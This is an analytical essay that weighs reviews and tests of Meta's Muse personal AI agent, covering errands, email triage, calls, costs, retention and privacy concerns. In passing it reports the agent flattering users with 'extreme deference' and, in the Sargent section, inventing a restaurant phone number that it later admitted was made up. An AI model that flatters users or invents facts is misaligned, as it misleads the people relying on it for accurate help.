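Natalie Fear of Creative Bloq, a site for designers, disliked the whole idea. In *Meta’s new AI avatar is making me feel infantilised* (2026), published on 25 September, she objected to being treated like a child, and an alternative headline calls the avatar a distraction from the bigger picture. Meta had just used its Connect event to announce avatars with an animated face, which make talking to Muse more like a video call, according to gen-ai.news' *Meta gives its Muse AI agent video avatars* (2026). Siegler had praised the earlier, simpler version nine days before, so he and Fear may not have been judging quite the same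 thing.

Axios reported at launch that people can name their agent, create its avatar and adjust how it communicates, so a user who feels patronised by the creature can change it. That addresses part of Fear's complaint, but Meta still chose how the agent addresses everybody by default, and many people never change default settings.

The more serious objection is that a cute character makes people less careful. Dellinger accuses Meta of trying to "chibi-wash" its image, from the Japanese word for a style of small, childlike cartoon figure, because affection for Jolly could make people forget the company's record with personal data. Meta's Alexandr Wang posted memes of Jolly for days after the launch, which at least shows how useful Meta found the character for publicity. The same worry appeared in articles about children. WIRED asked in a headline on 26 September why an agent for adults looks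 like a toy, and TechRadar's *Is Mark Zuckerberg's cute new AI assistant a surveillance trap?* reported alarm among child safety experts.

Meta could test this claim by showing the same permission screens to two groups of new users, one with Jolly and one with a plain icon, and comparing how many accounts they connect and how often they refuse a request. Without such a comparison, the critics' suspicion is reasonable but untested. Siegler's delight doesn't settle the question, because a person who had lowered his guard would probably also say the product felt friendly.

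Jonathan Bell calls Muse a "virtual furball", but he also says it can intrude on a conversation and respond with extreme deference. His complaint about its manner may matter more than the avatar's appearance. An assistant that always agrees is pleasant to use but may be worse at its job, because a good assistant sometimes has to tell people that the flight they want leaves too little time to change planes. Jonathan Bell had used Muse for a couple of weeks, much longer than Siegler or Karissa Bell, and such deference becomes more irritating with time. By late November he may also have been using a newer model than the September reviewers.

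### Return visits and correct results

By November there were some figures on Siegler's question of whether people would keep using Muse. ifeng reports more than 10 million downloads and says about a quarter of users open the agent every day. If every download were a separate user, that would be about 2.5 million people a day. But companies often calculate such a share only from recent users, which leaves out people who have stopped using the product. If only four million people had used Muse in the past month, for example, a quarter would be one million.

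Even on the lower figure, many people kept coming back to the app. That supports the reviewers who liked the design, since people would quickly stop using an app they couldn't understand or didn't enjoy. It is much weaker evidence of accuracy, because daily users may be checking a useful briefing, correcting yesterday's mistakes or playing with the avatar, and all of these count equally as use.

In an October interview, Wang described the spreadsheet Meta used to decide whether the agent was ready for release. It listed more than a hundred specific behaviours and abilities, each with a standard the agent had to meet and a threshold that would block the release. *Alexandr Wang谈打造Muse*, a Chinese account of the interview by 龙, quotes him as saying that 80 green lights and 20 red ones were not good enough. A specially trained version of Muse Spark 1.3 was the first to get a green light on every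 item. Meta set both the tests and the standards, and passing them evidently did not mean that ordinary errands would work on other companies' websites, since the first reviewers ran into outdated prices and login loops within a day.

One design review did include a range of tasks. Lenny's Newsletter (2026), a publication mainly for people who build software products, published it on the same day as Siegler's. The review's title states that Muse "gets consumer UX [user experience] right". According to ClawBeat's *Muse review* (2026), an AI-written summary, the reviewer tried the onboarding, calendar management, personal goals, a morning newsletter for the family, shopping in the browser and the animated avatar. ClawBeat says that Muse carried out varied tasks successfully, but ClawBeat gives no separate result for any of the six.

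Its general praise deserves little weight. ClawBeat's *Meta’s Muse Is Adults-Only. Why Does It Look Like a Kids’ Toy?* (2026) is meant to summarise the WIRED article but describes the website's cookie settings instead. The other summary lists tests specific enough to be believable, but its claim of success may be the AI's embellishment of a favourable title. Readers could take the review as proof that Muse can shop, or only that asking it to shop is easy. The title better supports the second reading.

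A reviewer can judge the onboarding and the avatar by trying them. Personal goals take weeks, so this review, published eight days after the launch, came too early to judge how well the agent helps with them.

Readers of the family newsletter can't see what it left out, which is also a weakness of the investor's morning email run. The newsletter resembles the school briefing that convinced Sarantakos to build Muse. If it missed a notice about a school trip, a parent might find out only when their child arrived without a packed lunch.

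## Trials of a week or more with personal accounts connected

Eli Tan of The New York Times, Lance Ulanoff of TechRadar and Stephen Radochia of Android Authority used Muse for longer than most early reviewers and gave it a good deal of access to their accounts. Longer trials can reveal occasional faults that a reviewer would miss on the first day, such as a morning briefing that leaves out an important notice once every two weeks. All three reviewers liked Muse, Tan most of all.

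### Eli Tan's two weeks

The New York Times published Tan's review on 22 September, two weeks after the launch. In the passages The Week quotes, he calls Muse "the most useful AI app I have ever used" and says he has given it dozens of everyday tasks. It ordered his groceries, looked up recipes and set his fantasy football lineups. It also booked dinners and made him a podcast, according to the reprint in The Star.

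He connected Muse to his bank accounts, Gmail, Google Docs, Google Sheets, Ticketmaster and the restaurant-booking service OpenTable. He could watch it work in a tiny browser window, moving through websites like a person with a mouse. It would not buy anything without checking with him first.

Tan says Muse ordered his groceries, so it must have got through the login and checkout of at least one shop. PYMNTS could not get Muse to reorder toilet paper, and the investor behind MBI Deep Dives reported no completed payment. The booking service may also explain why Muse booked dinners for Tan but not for PYMNTS. Tan had connected OpenTable, whereas PYMNTS had asked for a table through Resy, which is hostile to agents.

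Some of the other tasks are weaker evidence. Any chatbot can look up a recipe. A couple of rounds of fantasy football could not show whether Muse picks good teams, because luck decides so much of each week's score. Tan would have had to check the podcast against its sources to know whether it was accurate.

Tan's main reservation is that Muse required "my most personal data, and trust", in the words of The Star's summary. The Week says that this much access might be too much for some people. Tan granted it to get the most out of the agent. A more cautious person could probably repeat much of his trial with less access, since Muse can pay for groceries through Link without a connection to a bank account, and recipes and fantasy football don't need one either.

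Two weeks without an incident would be poor evidence that the agent could be trusted with personal accounts. If one user in a thousand suffered a serious leak each year, a reviewer's chance of suffering one in two weeks would be about 1 in 26,000. Even if the risk were ten times higher, nearly every reviewer would report no trouble. People deciding whether to connect a bank account therefore have to rely on what they know about Muse's design and about Meta.

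Longer use did not lead Reece Rogers of WIRED to share Tan's view. The Week, which also quotes Rogers, took the phrase "genuinely impressive" in its subheading from his praise of Muse's ability to browse the web for him. But he also wondered whether Muse was "more obsessed with collecting data about me" than with helping, and he grew more suspicious the more he used it. Each exchange began to seem to him like a pretext for giving Meta more information about himself.

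### The call to the dental insurer

Tan also had Muse call his dental insurer. Muse gave his member ID, answered a security question, and then waited on hold. When it reached a representative, it connected Tan to the call, as he had asked.

Muse waited on hold for Tan, who then spoke to the representative himself. This is useful, though he still had to be free when the representative answered. The call did not test whether Muse could dispute a claim or explain a complicated bill. Meta advertises that Muse can negotiate and get a bill lowered, which is much harder than reaching the right person.

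On the day Tan's review appeared, two news organisations reported that humans had been making some of Muse's calls. According to a Reuters story published by KSL, *Meta testing a 'human concierge' for its new personal AI agent, Muse*, Meta had employees try the calling feature in August and gradually gave it to users in the days after the launch. In mid-September it let trained contractors handle calls for half of its employees, but withdrew them after complaints. In *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans*, Koebler (2026) quotes an internal post to staff that described the product as confidential and "pre-launch".

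Tan does not work for Meta, so software probably made his call, though Koebler cautions that it is unclear how often a call goes to a person. Koebler also reports a more impressive call, but it is less certain that software made that one. Ravid Shwartz Ziv, an AI researcher at Meta, posted that Muse had got through a customer service menu, waited on hold, spoken to a representative and resolved his problem. As an employee, he could have been in the half of the staff whose calls were made by contractors.

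Another Meta employee's insurance company kept hanging up on Muse when it heard that the caller was an AI. Tan's insurer did not hang up, possibly because Muse gave the member ID and security answer to an automated system and Tan took over once a person answered. If so, other users might benefit from giving Muse the same instruction Tan did, to get them when a person answers.

A single call can't show how often Muse succeeds. If Muse completed only six calls in ten, a reviewer who made one call would still be more likely to see it succeed than fail. A Meta vice president told employees that, in some tests, human callers could raise the success rate to between 95% and 98%, but she did not give the lower rate for AI calls.

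Muse's password protection also can't cover the call, because Muse presumably has to know the answer to a security question to give it over the phone. Meta's employees worried that when a contractor made such a call, private details would reach a stranger in a call centre. One tester shared information assuming it would stay with the AI, and learned only afterwards that the caller had been human. Meta's spokesperson told Reuters that the company would release the feature only with proper disclosure.

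### Lance Ulanoff's missed message

In TechRadar's *I gave Muse access to my personal data*, published on 28 September, Ulanoff writes that his Muse had been helping him with work and holiday planning, and occasionally reminded him of something he might have forgotten. He named it Charlie and describes it as a fat, furry version of the Pillsbury doughboy, the mascot of an American baking brand. According to the full headline, he now knows why personal agents "are probably going to change the world".

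On the first day, he let Muse look through his inbox. It found an important message he had missed and drafted a reply, which he edited with Muse's help before Muse sent it. He admits to some trepidation about this and calls handing over his data a significant leap of faith.

Much of what he liked about that errand depended on his own involvement. He could tell at a glance that the message was important and unanswered, and he corrected the draft before it went out. If Muse had chosen a trivial message or written a clumsy reply, he would have lost only a minute. The investor was much worse off on DoorDash, because he could do nothing about the login loop except give up.

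Ulanoff considers proactivity, or offering help without being asked, to be Muse's defining feature. He says Muse differs from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude because it is always running. That difference did not last long, since OpenAI had announced its own always-on agents, called Dots, by early October. But a reviewer could hardly make his point about reminders after one day, because it takes time for an agent to learn what a person has promised to do and for the person to forget it.

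A mistaken reminder also does little harm, at least at first. Dismissing one about a bill that has already gone out takes a second or two, and a person might happily put up with several of those for each appointment saved. But if there are too many, the person stops reading them. A reviewer can't find out how many is too many in an afternoon, and it would help to know how many of Charlie's reminders in a typical week were about things Ulanoff had forgotten.

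His prediction goes well beyond his evidence. He writes that he had never before thrown himself into agents in this way, so he was discovering agents in general at the same time as Muse. His experience is good evidence that an agent can help a busy technology journalist with his email. To change the world, agents would also have to work for people with very different lives, and websites would have to allow them access. Amazon had started to block Muse eight days before his article appeared. TechRadar has published opposing views on the matter, including Moore's scornful column earlier in the month.

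### Stephen Radochia's week

Radochia reviewed Muse for Android Authority on 6 October, after a week of use that went better than he had expected. His account is the most useful of the three for judging how Muse handles routine work, because he set up a few recurring jobs and explains how he had to adjust them.

The first was a news digest. Every couple of hours, Muse searches the internet for the main stories on a wide range of subjects. It took a few messages back and forth to refine the selection, but he now gets a fairly diverse list of articles that match his interests.

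He also collects old electronics, such as Palm organisers and Apple PowerBook laptops, and told Muse to look for the best deals on eBay twice a day. The first list included some items in bad condition and others that were not quite what he wanted. He then told Muse to include only items that were new in their box or in excellent condition and had a fixed "Buy It Now" price, and to sort them by newest listing. After that, he says, it worked perfectly. The search used to take him half an hour in the evening, and the results are now ready when he finishes work.

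The most useful finding is that Muse failed at eBay shopping when the request was vague and succeeded when it was precise. A reviewer who saw only the first list, or only the later ones, would have missed this. The same thing happened when the investor had to tell Muse to go through the podcast instead of the press coverage. He did this within a day, so a correction doesn't always need a long trial. But Radochia could see whether the correction lasted, because the same job ran every morning and evening.

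His new instructions closely resemble the filters on eBay's own site, which also lets people save a search and receive alerts about new items. A patient collector could therefore have done much of this without an agent. Muse may still do better with vague descriptions or for someone who collects many different things, and typing a sentence is easier than setting up a dozen saved searches. But its advantage is smaller than the half hour suggests, because he could already have saved some of that time with eBay's tools.

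Radochia gets many emails from public relations agencies. The third job he gave Muse was to find the ones offering products for him to review. It found an important one he had overlooked. It also keeps track of whether he has replied and what the agencies send back.

Ulanoff had much the same experience, and the investor had liked searching four inboxes at once, so several people who worked separately found Muse good at email. None of them reports how many important messages it missed, and a story about one rescued email doesn't show this. Someone could measure it by reading every message for a week and marking the important ones before looking at Muse's list. If Muse had found 17 of 20 marked messages, it would be useful as a second check but not reliable enough to replace reading the inbox.

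Radochia didn't test purchasing, the step PYMNTS could not complete. He writes that he still doesn't know how comfortable he is with an AI buying things for him, and in the eBay task Muse makes a list for him to choose from. His praise is therefore compatible with PYMNTS's complaints. Someone who agreed with both could use Muse to find an old laptop and then buy it themselves.

He prefers Claude for coding and keeps a running conversation in ChatGPT for general questions. But he keeps Muse on his phone's home screen, a place he says no other model or agent has earned to the same degree.

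### The cost of a light week and a heavy one

With all these jobs running, Radochia uses about 6% of his weekly allowance a day, while the investor used 81% of his in about a day. The free plan allows 100 million Muse tokens a week, and the $20 plan allows 500 million.

If Radochia was on the free plan, his 6% a day was 6 million tokens, or 42 million a week, and he could have more than doubled his use without paying. The investor's 81 million a day is 13.5 times as much, and would use up the free allowance in about 30 hours and the $20 plan's allowance early on the seventh day.

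Radochia praises the free tier just before he gives his 6% figure, which suggests he was using it, but he doesn't say so outright. He also writes that for $20 Muse produces value he can see every week. If he was already paying, 6% would be 30 million tokens a day, and the same jobs would use up the free allowance in a little over three days.

| Pace of use | Tokens per week | Free plan (100 million) | $20 plan (500 million) |
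|---|---|---|---|
| Radochia, if on the free plan | 42 million | 42% used | 8% used |
| Radochia, if on the $20 plan | 210 million | Runs out after 3.3 days | 42% used |
| MBI Deep Dives | 567 million | Runs out after 1.2 days | Runs out after 6.2 days |

The interpretation that the use was free is more likely, and it fits Meta's claim that Muse is free for most of what people need. The investor's figure comes from a day of deliberate testing, whereas Radochia's covers a few jobs he had already set up and wanted to keep.

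Many new users will probably do a bit of both. Someone who uses the agent like the investor on the first day and like Radochia for the next six would use 117 million tokens, 81 million of them on the first day. They would hit the free limit early on the fifth day and might conclude that they needed a subscription. In the second week they would use only 42 million, so it would be sensible to wait until then before paying.

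For someone who needs the $20 plan, the price is easy to justify if Muse saves as much time as Radochia says. The eBay search alone would save him half an hour a night, or 15 hours a month, at about $1.33 an hour. The plan is harder to justify for someone who enjoys the searching, as many collectors do, or who could get most of the benefit from eBay's free alerts. Radochia can't imagine running anything intense enough to justify the $100 plan.

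### Satisfied users and the people who stop

Even if every one of Tan's dozens of tasks had gone well, Muse could still fail fairly often. Under a rough statistical rule called the rule of three, if something works n times in a row, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 divided by n, at 95% confidence. For 36 successful tasks, that is about 8%. Someone who gave Muse five tasks a day could then see a failure every two or three days, which would still be consistent with Tan's experience.

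The rule also works only if the tasks are alike, and Tan's were not. Thirty successful recipe searches would not show whether Muse can get through to an insurer. For the riskier jobs, the relevant count is how many times he tried each one, which for some may have been once.

Favourable long reviews also come disproportionately from people who had a reason to keep using the app. According to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026), the market research firm Sensor Tower put the app's seven-day retention in the United States at 30%. This usually means that about 70% of new users did not open the app a week after installing it. Most of them will never publish a review, so people who read only the accounts of those who stayed will get too favourable an impression.

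Still, 30% is not a bad figure, as people abandon many phone apps faster. Meta was also advertising heavily, devoting an estimated 39% of its advertising spending to Muse in the first part of October, up from 23% in September, which must have brought in many people who were only curious. Some of the other 70% may have been using Muse in WhatsApp or letting it run in the background.

Ryan Broderick, who writes the newsletter Garbage Day, is one of the few people who got stuck at the start and wrote about it. He set aside 22 September to play with Muse, which he found free and fairly easy to set up. Broderick (2026) admits in *Am I too boring to need an AI agent?* that he had no idea what he was supposed to do with it. Tan's review, which covers dozens of tasks, came out the same day.

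The blogger Nick Heer, who had read it, came to a similar conclusion without trying Muse himself. In *Muse Is What Meta Means by 'Personal Superintelligence'*, Heer (2026) goes through his to-do list and finds plants to water, rooms to clean, groceries to buy and household repairs to make. Muse could call someone to do the repairs, but that would cost far more than doing them himself. He also points out that automatic bill payments have existed for decades. Buying a ticket through a computer in a data centre seems excessive to him when he has to confirm the purchase anyway.

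Heer's list is a fair challenge to Tan's, and only groceries appear on both. It is less of a challenge to Radochia, who also had no obvious need for an agent until he thought of a hobby he was neglecting. Heer might find a similar use after a week, or he might find none and delete the app. He doubts that software can do much of what fills his time, and even a perfectly reliable Muse would not change that much.

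All of these writers work online, so they are unrepresentative of some Muse users. In *Meta's Muse AI Is Winning Over Older Adults. Privacy Experts Are Worried*, Chow (2026) reports that older Americans use Muse for companionship as well as everyday tasks. A retired man who uses Muse for conversation in the evening may not care whether it can sort press releases. He may also tell it far more about himself than Radochia did, and have nobody to notice if it gives him bad advice.

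## Tests with set tasks and comparisons with rival agents

Tan, Ulanoff and Radochia gave Muse jobs as they came up, and readers can't tell how many unmentioned jobs went badly. A reviewer who works through a list and reports every result is less likely to leave out failures. PYMNTS set Muse three errands in the first days and reported that it struggled with all of them. Later tests used longer lists, and their verdicts ranged from mostly unsuccessful to flawless. Much of the difference came from which tasks the reviewers chose.

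### Nine jobs, many of them for a parent

The test with the fullest record of failures is hard to trace. Pareesa Afreen summarises it in *Meta’s Muse AI took over real life tasks, here’s where it failed* (2026), published on 19 September in the Pakistani newspaper The News International. She writes that "one writer" gave Muse access to email, credit cards and health data, but she doesn't name the writer or the publication, or give the exact instructions. People who follow reviews of Muse may already have read this test under its author's name and could mistakenly count it twice.

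The summary covers nine jobs, and Muse managed three of them.

| Job | Result | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Sort a cluttered inbox | Done | Muse made a daily digest of important emails |
| Go through credit card statements | Done | Muse found an unused subscription worth cancelling |
| Review resting heart rate from Apple Health | Done | Muse suggested better sleep |
| Organise a birthday party at a trampoline park | Failed | The job relied heavily on human judgement |
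| Complete a school sign-up form | Failed | A Google login blocked Muse |
| Read a Girl Scouts planning discussion | Failed | The discussion was in WhatsApp, where Muse could not see it |
| Renew a Girl Scouts membership | Failed | The payment page timed out |
| Book an annual physical | Failed | Muse could not get past an insurance check |
| Set up a repeat cookie order timed to a menstrual cycle | Failed | Period-tracking apps don't sync with Muse |

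In all three successes, Muse reported on information that the writer had already connected. Five of the six failures happened because Muse could not reach the information it needed or get past a login, payment or verification page. Dave Lee, whom The Week cites, says an agent is only as good as the services it can use, and PYMNTS had reached a similar view. The sixth failure, the party, had a different cause, and a parent might not want an agent to decide which children to invite.

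Muse may have been unable to reach the Girl Scouts discussion because WhatsApp encrypts users' chats so that only the participants can read them. Meta owns WhatsApp, and people can talk to Muse in it, but that chat is separate from their others. Siegler had expected WhatsApp to help make up for the lack of access to Apple's Messages, but in this case it did not. The writer could have pasted in the relevant messages, but finding them in a long discussion is most of the work.

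The writer lost time and some privacy in the attempt to book a physical. Muse collected the writer's date of birth and the last four digits of their Social Security number, which American organisations often use to confirm identity, and then got stuck on the insurance check. Muse had done better with Tan's dental insurer, but it only had to reach a representative. Muse could spare users some of this by finding out everything a clinic requires before asking for personal details.

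Muse's smaller mistake on the cookie order was adding fees for same-day delivery, which the writer didn't want. It noticed this itself before the cancellation. It had also corrected the price of the investor's jacket before he paid. Both corrections are encouraging, though they don't show how many mistakes Muse misses.

The News International does not report whether the writer checked the three successes. The subscription would have been easy to check, since people usually know whether they use one. The health advice, which Afreen calls reasonable if unremarkable, is harder to judge. Better sleep would help many people, so Muse could have given the same advice without looking at the data. The writer could have tested this by asking about a very different set of heart readings.

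### A family of five and ten automated tasks

Tom's Guide's *I used Meta Muse as an AI house manager*, published on 4 October, gives a much happier account of family life. Amanda Caswell has three children and has to keep track of soccer games, tournaments, and therapy and dentist appointments. Her calendar used to be spread across her phone, the fridge, a chat with her husband, sticky notes and her memory. She handed the household's administration to Muse, and the article describes the family as "more organized than ever".

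The two writers may have needed different things, which would explain why this result seems to contradict the earlier test, in which Muse did badly at children's administration. Caswell describes scattered information. Muse can read a calendar or an inbox, and somebody can type in whatever is on the fridge. The unnamed writer wanted Muse to deal with a school, a club and a party venue. An agent could be excellent at reminding a parent that a membership runs out on Friday and still be unable to renew it.

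In her verdict, Caswell also compares Muse with sticky notes. Some of the improvement probably came from putting everything in one place, which a free shared calendar would have done too. To find out what Muse added beyond that, she would have had to use such a calendar for a few weeks and compare how many appointments the family missed with each. Muse had been available for less than four weeks when Tom's Guide published her article, so she had little time for such a test.

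Parents also have to think about their children's privacy. Muse is only for adults, but a parent who uses it as Caswell did gives it information about their children, which in her family could include therapy appointments. Meta may train its models on this information unless the parent opts out.

Three days later, Elton Jones was even more enthusiastic in Tom's Guide's *I used Muse to automate 10 tasks, from reminders to trip alerts*. The full headline includes the words "can't believe how well Meta's AI handled everything". He writes that Muse deserves a place on his iPhone beside ChatGPT and Genspark, another AI app, though he isn't giving up either.

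Reminders and trip alerts suit an agent that keeps running after the user closes the app. A reminder is one of the easiest jobs to get right, because it needs only a time and a message, and phones have handled them for years. A trip alert is harder to get right and much harder to test. If a flight leaves on time, the traveller should hear nothing from Muse whether the alert works or not. A reviewer could learn more by asking Muse to watch 20 flights on a stormy day and comparing its messages with the airlines' own.

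Taken literally, Jones's headline means that Muse succeeded at all ten tasks. As with Tan's tasks, a short run of successes is compatible with a fairly high failure rate, in this case up to about 26% if the tasks were equally difficult.

Both verdicts in Tom's Guide describe the final result without mentioning how often Jones or Caswell had to correct Muse. Someone deciding whether to copy them would want to know how many requests Muse needed, since Radochia's eBay search went from a poor result to a good one after one correction.

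### Mikah Sargent's six jobs

Sargent set two simple jobs, two hard ones and two weird ones. His test is the easiest to repeat because TWiT's guide of 15 October gives his instructions word for word. TWiT labels the guide as AI-generated and human-reviewed, so the video is more reliable if the two differ.

He first asked Muse for a message every Thursday at 9 a.m. Pacific time with the week's three biggest AI stories, each in one line with a link. Muse confirmed the schedule and added the job to its list. The guide doesn't describe any message Muse later sent, so the test shows that Muse can accept the job but not that it picks the right stories.

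Sargent then asked for a table of three well-reviewed ramen restaurants nearby that stay open after nine on Fridays, with prices and links. Muse found three, open until 10 p.m., 11 p.m. and midnight. It also included a gluten-free option, because it already had the information that he needs one. The guide advises readers to check such hours in a maps app or on the restaurant's own site, but doesn't say that Sargent did. The advice is sensible because, in an early review that the guide mentions, Muse gave a phone number for a restaurant and later replied that it had made the number up.

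The first hard job was to plan a Saturday day trip for two, within two hours' drive and for less than $200 in petrol, food and tickets. Muse had to check that every stop was open and produce an itinerary Sargent could share. He could watch it search and narrow down the options in the activity view. It chose the Columbia River Gorge because the alternatives looked rainier, and planned scenic stops, a fish hatchery, a lunch with gluten-free choices and a visit to a farm. It estimated the cost at about $130, including $10 for a parking permit, and delivered a PDF with photographs.

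TWiT doesn't report that Sargent took the trip, so the $130 remains Muse's estimate. That matters little, because even if the real cost were 50% higher, it would come to only $195. An error in the opening hours would matter more, because if the farm were closed that Saturday, he would have driven there for nothing. The guide doesn't mention checking any stop's own website.

Sargent did check the other hard job, a simple web page that counts the glasses of water he drinks each day, with one big button to add a glass. Muse gave the work to a helper agent, which finished in a couple of minutes. The page also had an undo button, an adjustable daily goal and a seven-day chart, none of which he had requested. When he left the page and came back, the count was still there. This was a useful test, because a badly made page would have reset to zero. He would have needed a week to see whether the chart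 worked too.

The weird jobs had no right answers. At Sargent's request, Muse took the name Captain Toast, talked like a 1940s radio announcer and made a picture of itself at its radio desk. It also wrote and voiced a short podcast in which two hosts argue about whether a hot dog is a sandwich. Sargent found the podcast entertaining but did not feel Muse could replace him yet. The investor's request for the main points of real episodes was a better test of whether Muse can be trusted with audio, because that task required accuracy.

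The guide reports no corrections on any of the six jobs, and the jobs as described needed no login to another company's website. Sargent says he would rather buy things and talk to people himself, but he says this out of caution, as he did not ask Muse to pay for anything or write to anybody. The unnamed writer's failures at the payment page and the insurance check give Sargent's advice some support.

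Sargent's results also depended on his history with Muse. TWiT singled out Muse's memory of his preferences. Someone who typed the same ramen request into a new account would probably not get the gluten-free option, but that wouldn't mean Muse had become worse. The model may also have changed, because Meta announced Muse Wonder three days before the guide appeared, and the guide doesn't specify which model Sargent used.

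### How the choice of jobs shaped the results

The verdicts are hard to compare because the reviewers chose their own tasks. The unnamed writer's review could have been as favourable as Sargent's if the writer had stopped after the inbox, the card statements and the heart rate, and Sargent's might have been much harsher if he had asked Muse to renew a club membership and book a doctor's appointment. An overall success rate for all the tests would therefore be misleading, because it would depend mainly on how many reviewers had asked for a podcast and how many for a doctor's appointment.

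Sargent wanted to show viewers how an agent differs from a chatbot, and a varied set of jobs did that well. According to The News International, the unnamed writer wanted to see whether Muse could reduce the work of "real, messy personal tasks". That is closer to what most people want to know before they connect their accounts, so this test is probably the better guide for them, even though it was reported second-hand.

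Neither account mentions anyone running a one-off job twice. The Girl Scouts payment page timed out, possibly because of a temporary fault on the website, and Muse might have been able to renew the membership an hour later. The WhatsApp job would have failed again under the same conditions because Muse couldn't see the discussion. It is fair to count both as failures, since the writer still had to do each job.

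Successful tests need repeating too, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Muse might have suggested a restaurant that closes at nine if Sargent had asked again. He could have sent the ramen request five times and looked up the hours of each restaurant Muse suggested, which would have taken perhaps 20 minutes and made his result much stronger.

The unnamed writer and PYMNTS deserve credit for reporting failures, and especially for explaining them. Their explanations show that Muse might do better for a reader who keeps the Girl Scouts' messages in email or whose clinic has a simpler booking page. A plain list of passes and failures would have left this out, along with partial progress such as the details Muse had already collected for the physical. That progress is useful only if the user can continue from there.

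A better test could be simple and inexpensive. A reviewer could write out the household's whole to-do list before thinking about what Muse is good at, then give it every item. They could retry each failure the next day, note every time they had to step in, and check the results with the school or the restaurant. Heer's list of plants to water and rooms to clean suggests that Muse would be unable to do many of the items, but it would still be useful to know how many.

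### Muse against Dots and other agents

Comparisons with rivals have the same problem, and also require giving both agents the same jobs. The investor did this, though only briefly, when he gave Instinct and Muse identical Airbnb and DoorDash requests. Caswell's comparison of Muse with OpenAI's Dots, published by Tom's Guide on 30 September as *Meta Muse vs ChatGPT Dots*, seems to have been of a different kind. Her main point is that the two agents differ in abilities and purpose, though she writes that people might think the companies had launched essentially the same agent three weeks apart.

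Its headline and introduction therefore describe a comparison of features and don't mention a shared set of tasks. Caswell also had little time to run one. Three weeks after Muse's launch was 29 September, the day before the article appeared, so unless OpenAI gave her early access, she could have used Dots for only a day or two. That is long enough to see how each agent is set up and what it can connect to, but not to learn which sends better reminders or makes fewer mistakes with a family's calendar, so the article isn't reliable evidence on either point.

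A person who wants groceries delivered needs to know which agent can order them, and only giving both agents the same task can settle that. Comparing features first still has some merit, because if OpenAI designed Dots for different work, a list of household errands would favour Muse, just as a list of office jobs might favour Dots.

Radochia (2026) had more time with both agents. In *I tested Meta Muse and ChatGPT Dots*, published on 14 November, he said he was staying with Muse "for now". AI tools on his phone had felt useless to him and still did. ChatGPT and Claude had seemed much more promising on his desktop, but he doubted that casual users would take to them easily. He considers both new agents friendlier and easier to use.

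His preference is still not an even comparison, because he started using Muse first. By early October he had set up and corrected several recurring jobs in it. If he kept those jobs running, Muse had more than a month to learn his habits before he chose between the agents. The investor had predicted that people would be reluctant to start again with another agent, and Radochia may be an example. He could have reduced Muse's advantage by opening new accounts with both agents on the same day, connecting the same services and giving them the same eBay instructions. Without that, his choice is more useful to people who already use Muse than to people who use neither agent.

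His colleague Singh (2026) made the opposite recommendation without relying on performance. *5 AI apps you should use instead of Meta Muse*, published by Android Authority on 11 October, suggests five alternatives, starting with Anthropic's Claude Cowork. Singh argues that Meta's past privacy lapses are a valid reason to look for something safer. That may be enough for people who would never give Meta access to their inbox, since they don't need to know how well Muse sorts it.

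To show that another agent is safer than Muse, a reviewer would have to compare what each company can read, how long it keeps the data and whether it trains on the data by default. Meta's reputation is a reason to ask these questions about Muse, but the answers for the other five could still be disappointing. Switching agents also might not fix the failures reviewers encountered. Amazon was working to block agents from Google and OpenAI as well as Muse, and the Google login in front of the school form could stop another company's agent too.

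## The case against Muse in opinion columns

Singh advised readers to avoid Muse because of Meta's record on privacy, regardless of what the agent could do. Several columnists had already attacked it for broader reasons in September. They sometimes treat three separate claims as one: that Muse does not work, that it is not worth using even when it does, and that people should not trust Meta with their data. Each claim needs different evidence, and a reader can accept one and reject the rest.

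Technology blogger John Gruber, who writes Daring Fireball, called Muse "groundbreaking technically" in a post that Reece (2026) quotes. Two days later, Gruber objected to Alexandr Wang's statement that Muse solves problems until only "the wanting and the dreaming" remain for people. Gruber thinks that making and doing things gives life its worth. Reece, also a technology blogger, took Wang to mean that people would have more time for work that matters. He liked that idea but still worried about giving Meta so much power. Neither blogger reported how often Muse completes errands correctly.

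### What counts as real work

Moore's column appeared in TechRadar's Pro section on 12 September, four days after the launch, and TechRadar labels it as opinion. The headline refers to "a work accessory designed by people who don't do real work", and the line below it reads "Meta's Muse wants to take the life out of your life". Neither line mentions a trial of Muse, so neither should count as a test result. Editors often write headlines, so Moore may not have written this one.

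Together the two lines suggest that the people who built Muse spend their days on messages, meetings and bookings, and have mistaken these for work in general. The argument goes that they then applied the same thinking to private life, where planning a holiday or a dinner is part of the pleasure, so an agent that does the planning takes away some of that pleasure. This reading is based only on the headline and the line below it, and Moore's own argument may be subtler.

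The jibe about work is partly fair. Muse can't lay bricks or look after a patient, and most of the reviewers who liked its help with their jobs work at a desk. Ulanoff and Radochia, both journalists, were glad that it found emails they had missed. But paperwork is also work, and a builder who has to send invoices and move appointments after dinner may resent it more than a journalist does.

The word "accessory" also poorly describes the tasks reviewers gave Muse, which mostly involved groceries, restaurant tables, old laptops and children's activities. The label has had more basis since 28 September, when Meta announced the Meta Enterprise Platform, a business unit that will offer the Muse agent to companies (Wright, 2026, *Meta Goes All-In On AI for Businesses Before Muse Goes Horribly Wrong*).

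The complaint about private life is harder to dismiss. In its launch announcement, Meta (2026) describes a dinner party for which Muse suggests the menu, keeps track of the guests' dietary restrictions and then sends the invitations. Someone who loves cooking for friends might want to hand over only some of these tasks. They might hate having a menu suggested but be grateful for a reminder that one guest can't eat nuts.

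A more damaging criticism than Moore's would be that Muse gets stuck on the chores people most want to be rid of. In the test The News International summarised, it failed at school forms and insurance checks, which few people would miss doing. It did, however, wait on hold for Tan.

### A fallen branch and some ceramic bowls

In *Meta's New A.I. Agent For Losers*, published on 24 September in his newsletter Today in Tabs, Foster (2026) makes a fuller argument about which tasks to keep. He bases it on two reviews, Tan's and one by Allison Johnson of The Verge. His summary makes Tan's two weeks with Muse look less impressive than the review's headline, which is the only place the phrase "blown away" appears. Muse put Tan's card statements into a spreadsheet and found a duplicate subscription, but it could not buy him cinema or baseball tickets, and he disliked the podcast it made.

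For Johnson, Muse emailed a landscaper and a junk remover. It put a $7 part for an espresso machine in an online basket but could not order it, and it failed to change her security system subscription. Foster chose details for a comic attack, so his list is not a reliable full record of either trial. He also wrongly describes Muse as being for people who want to spend $20 to $100 a month, since the basic service is free.

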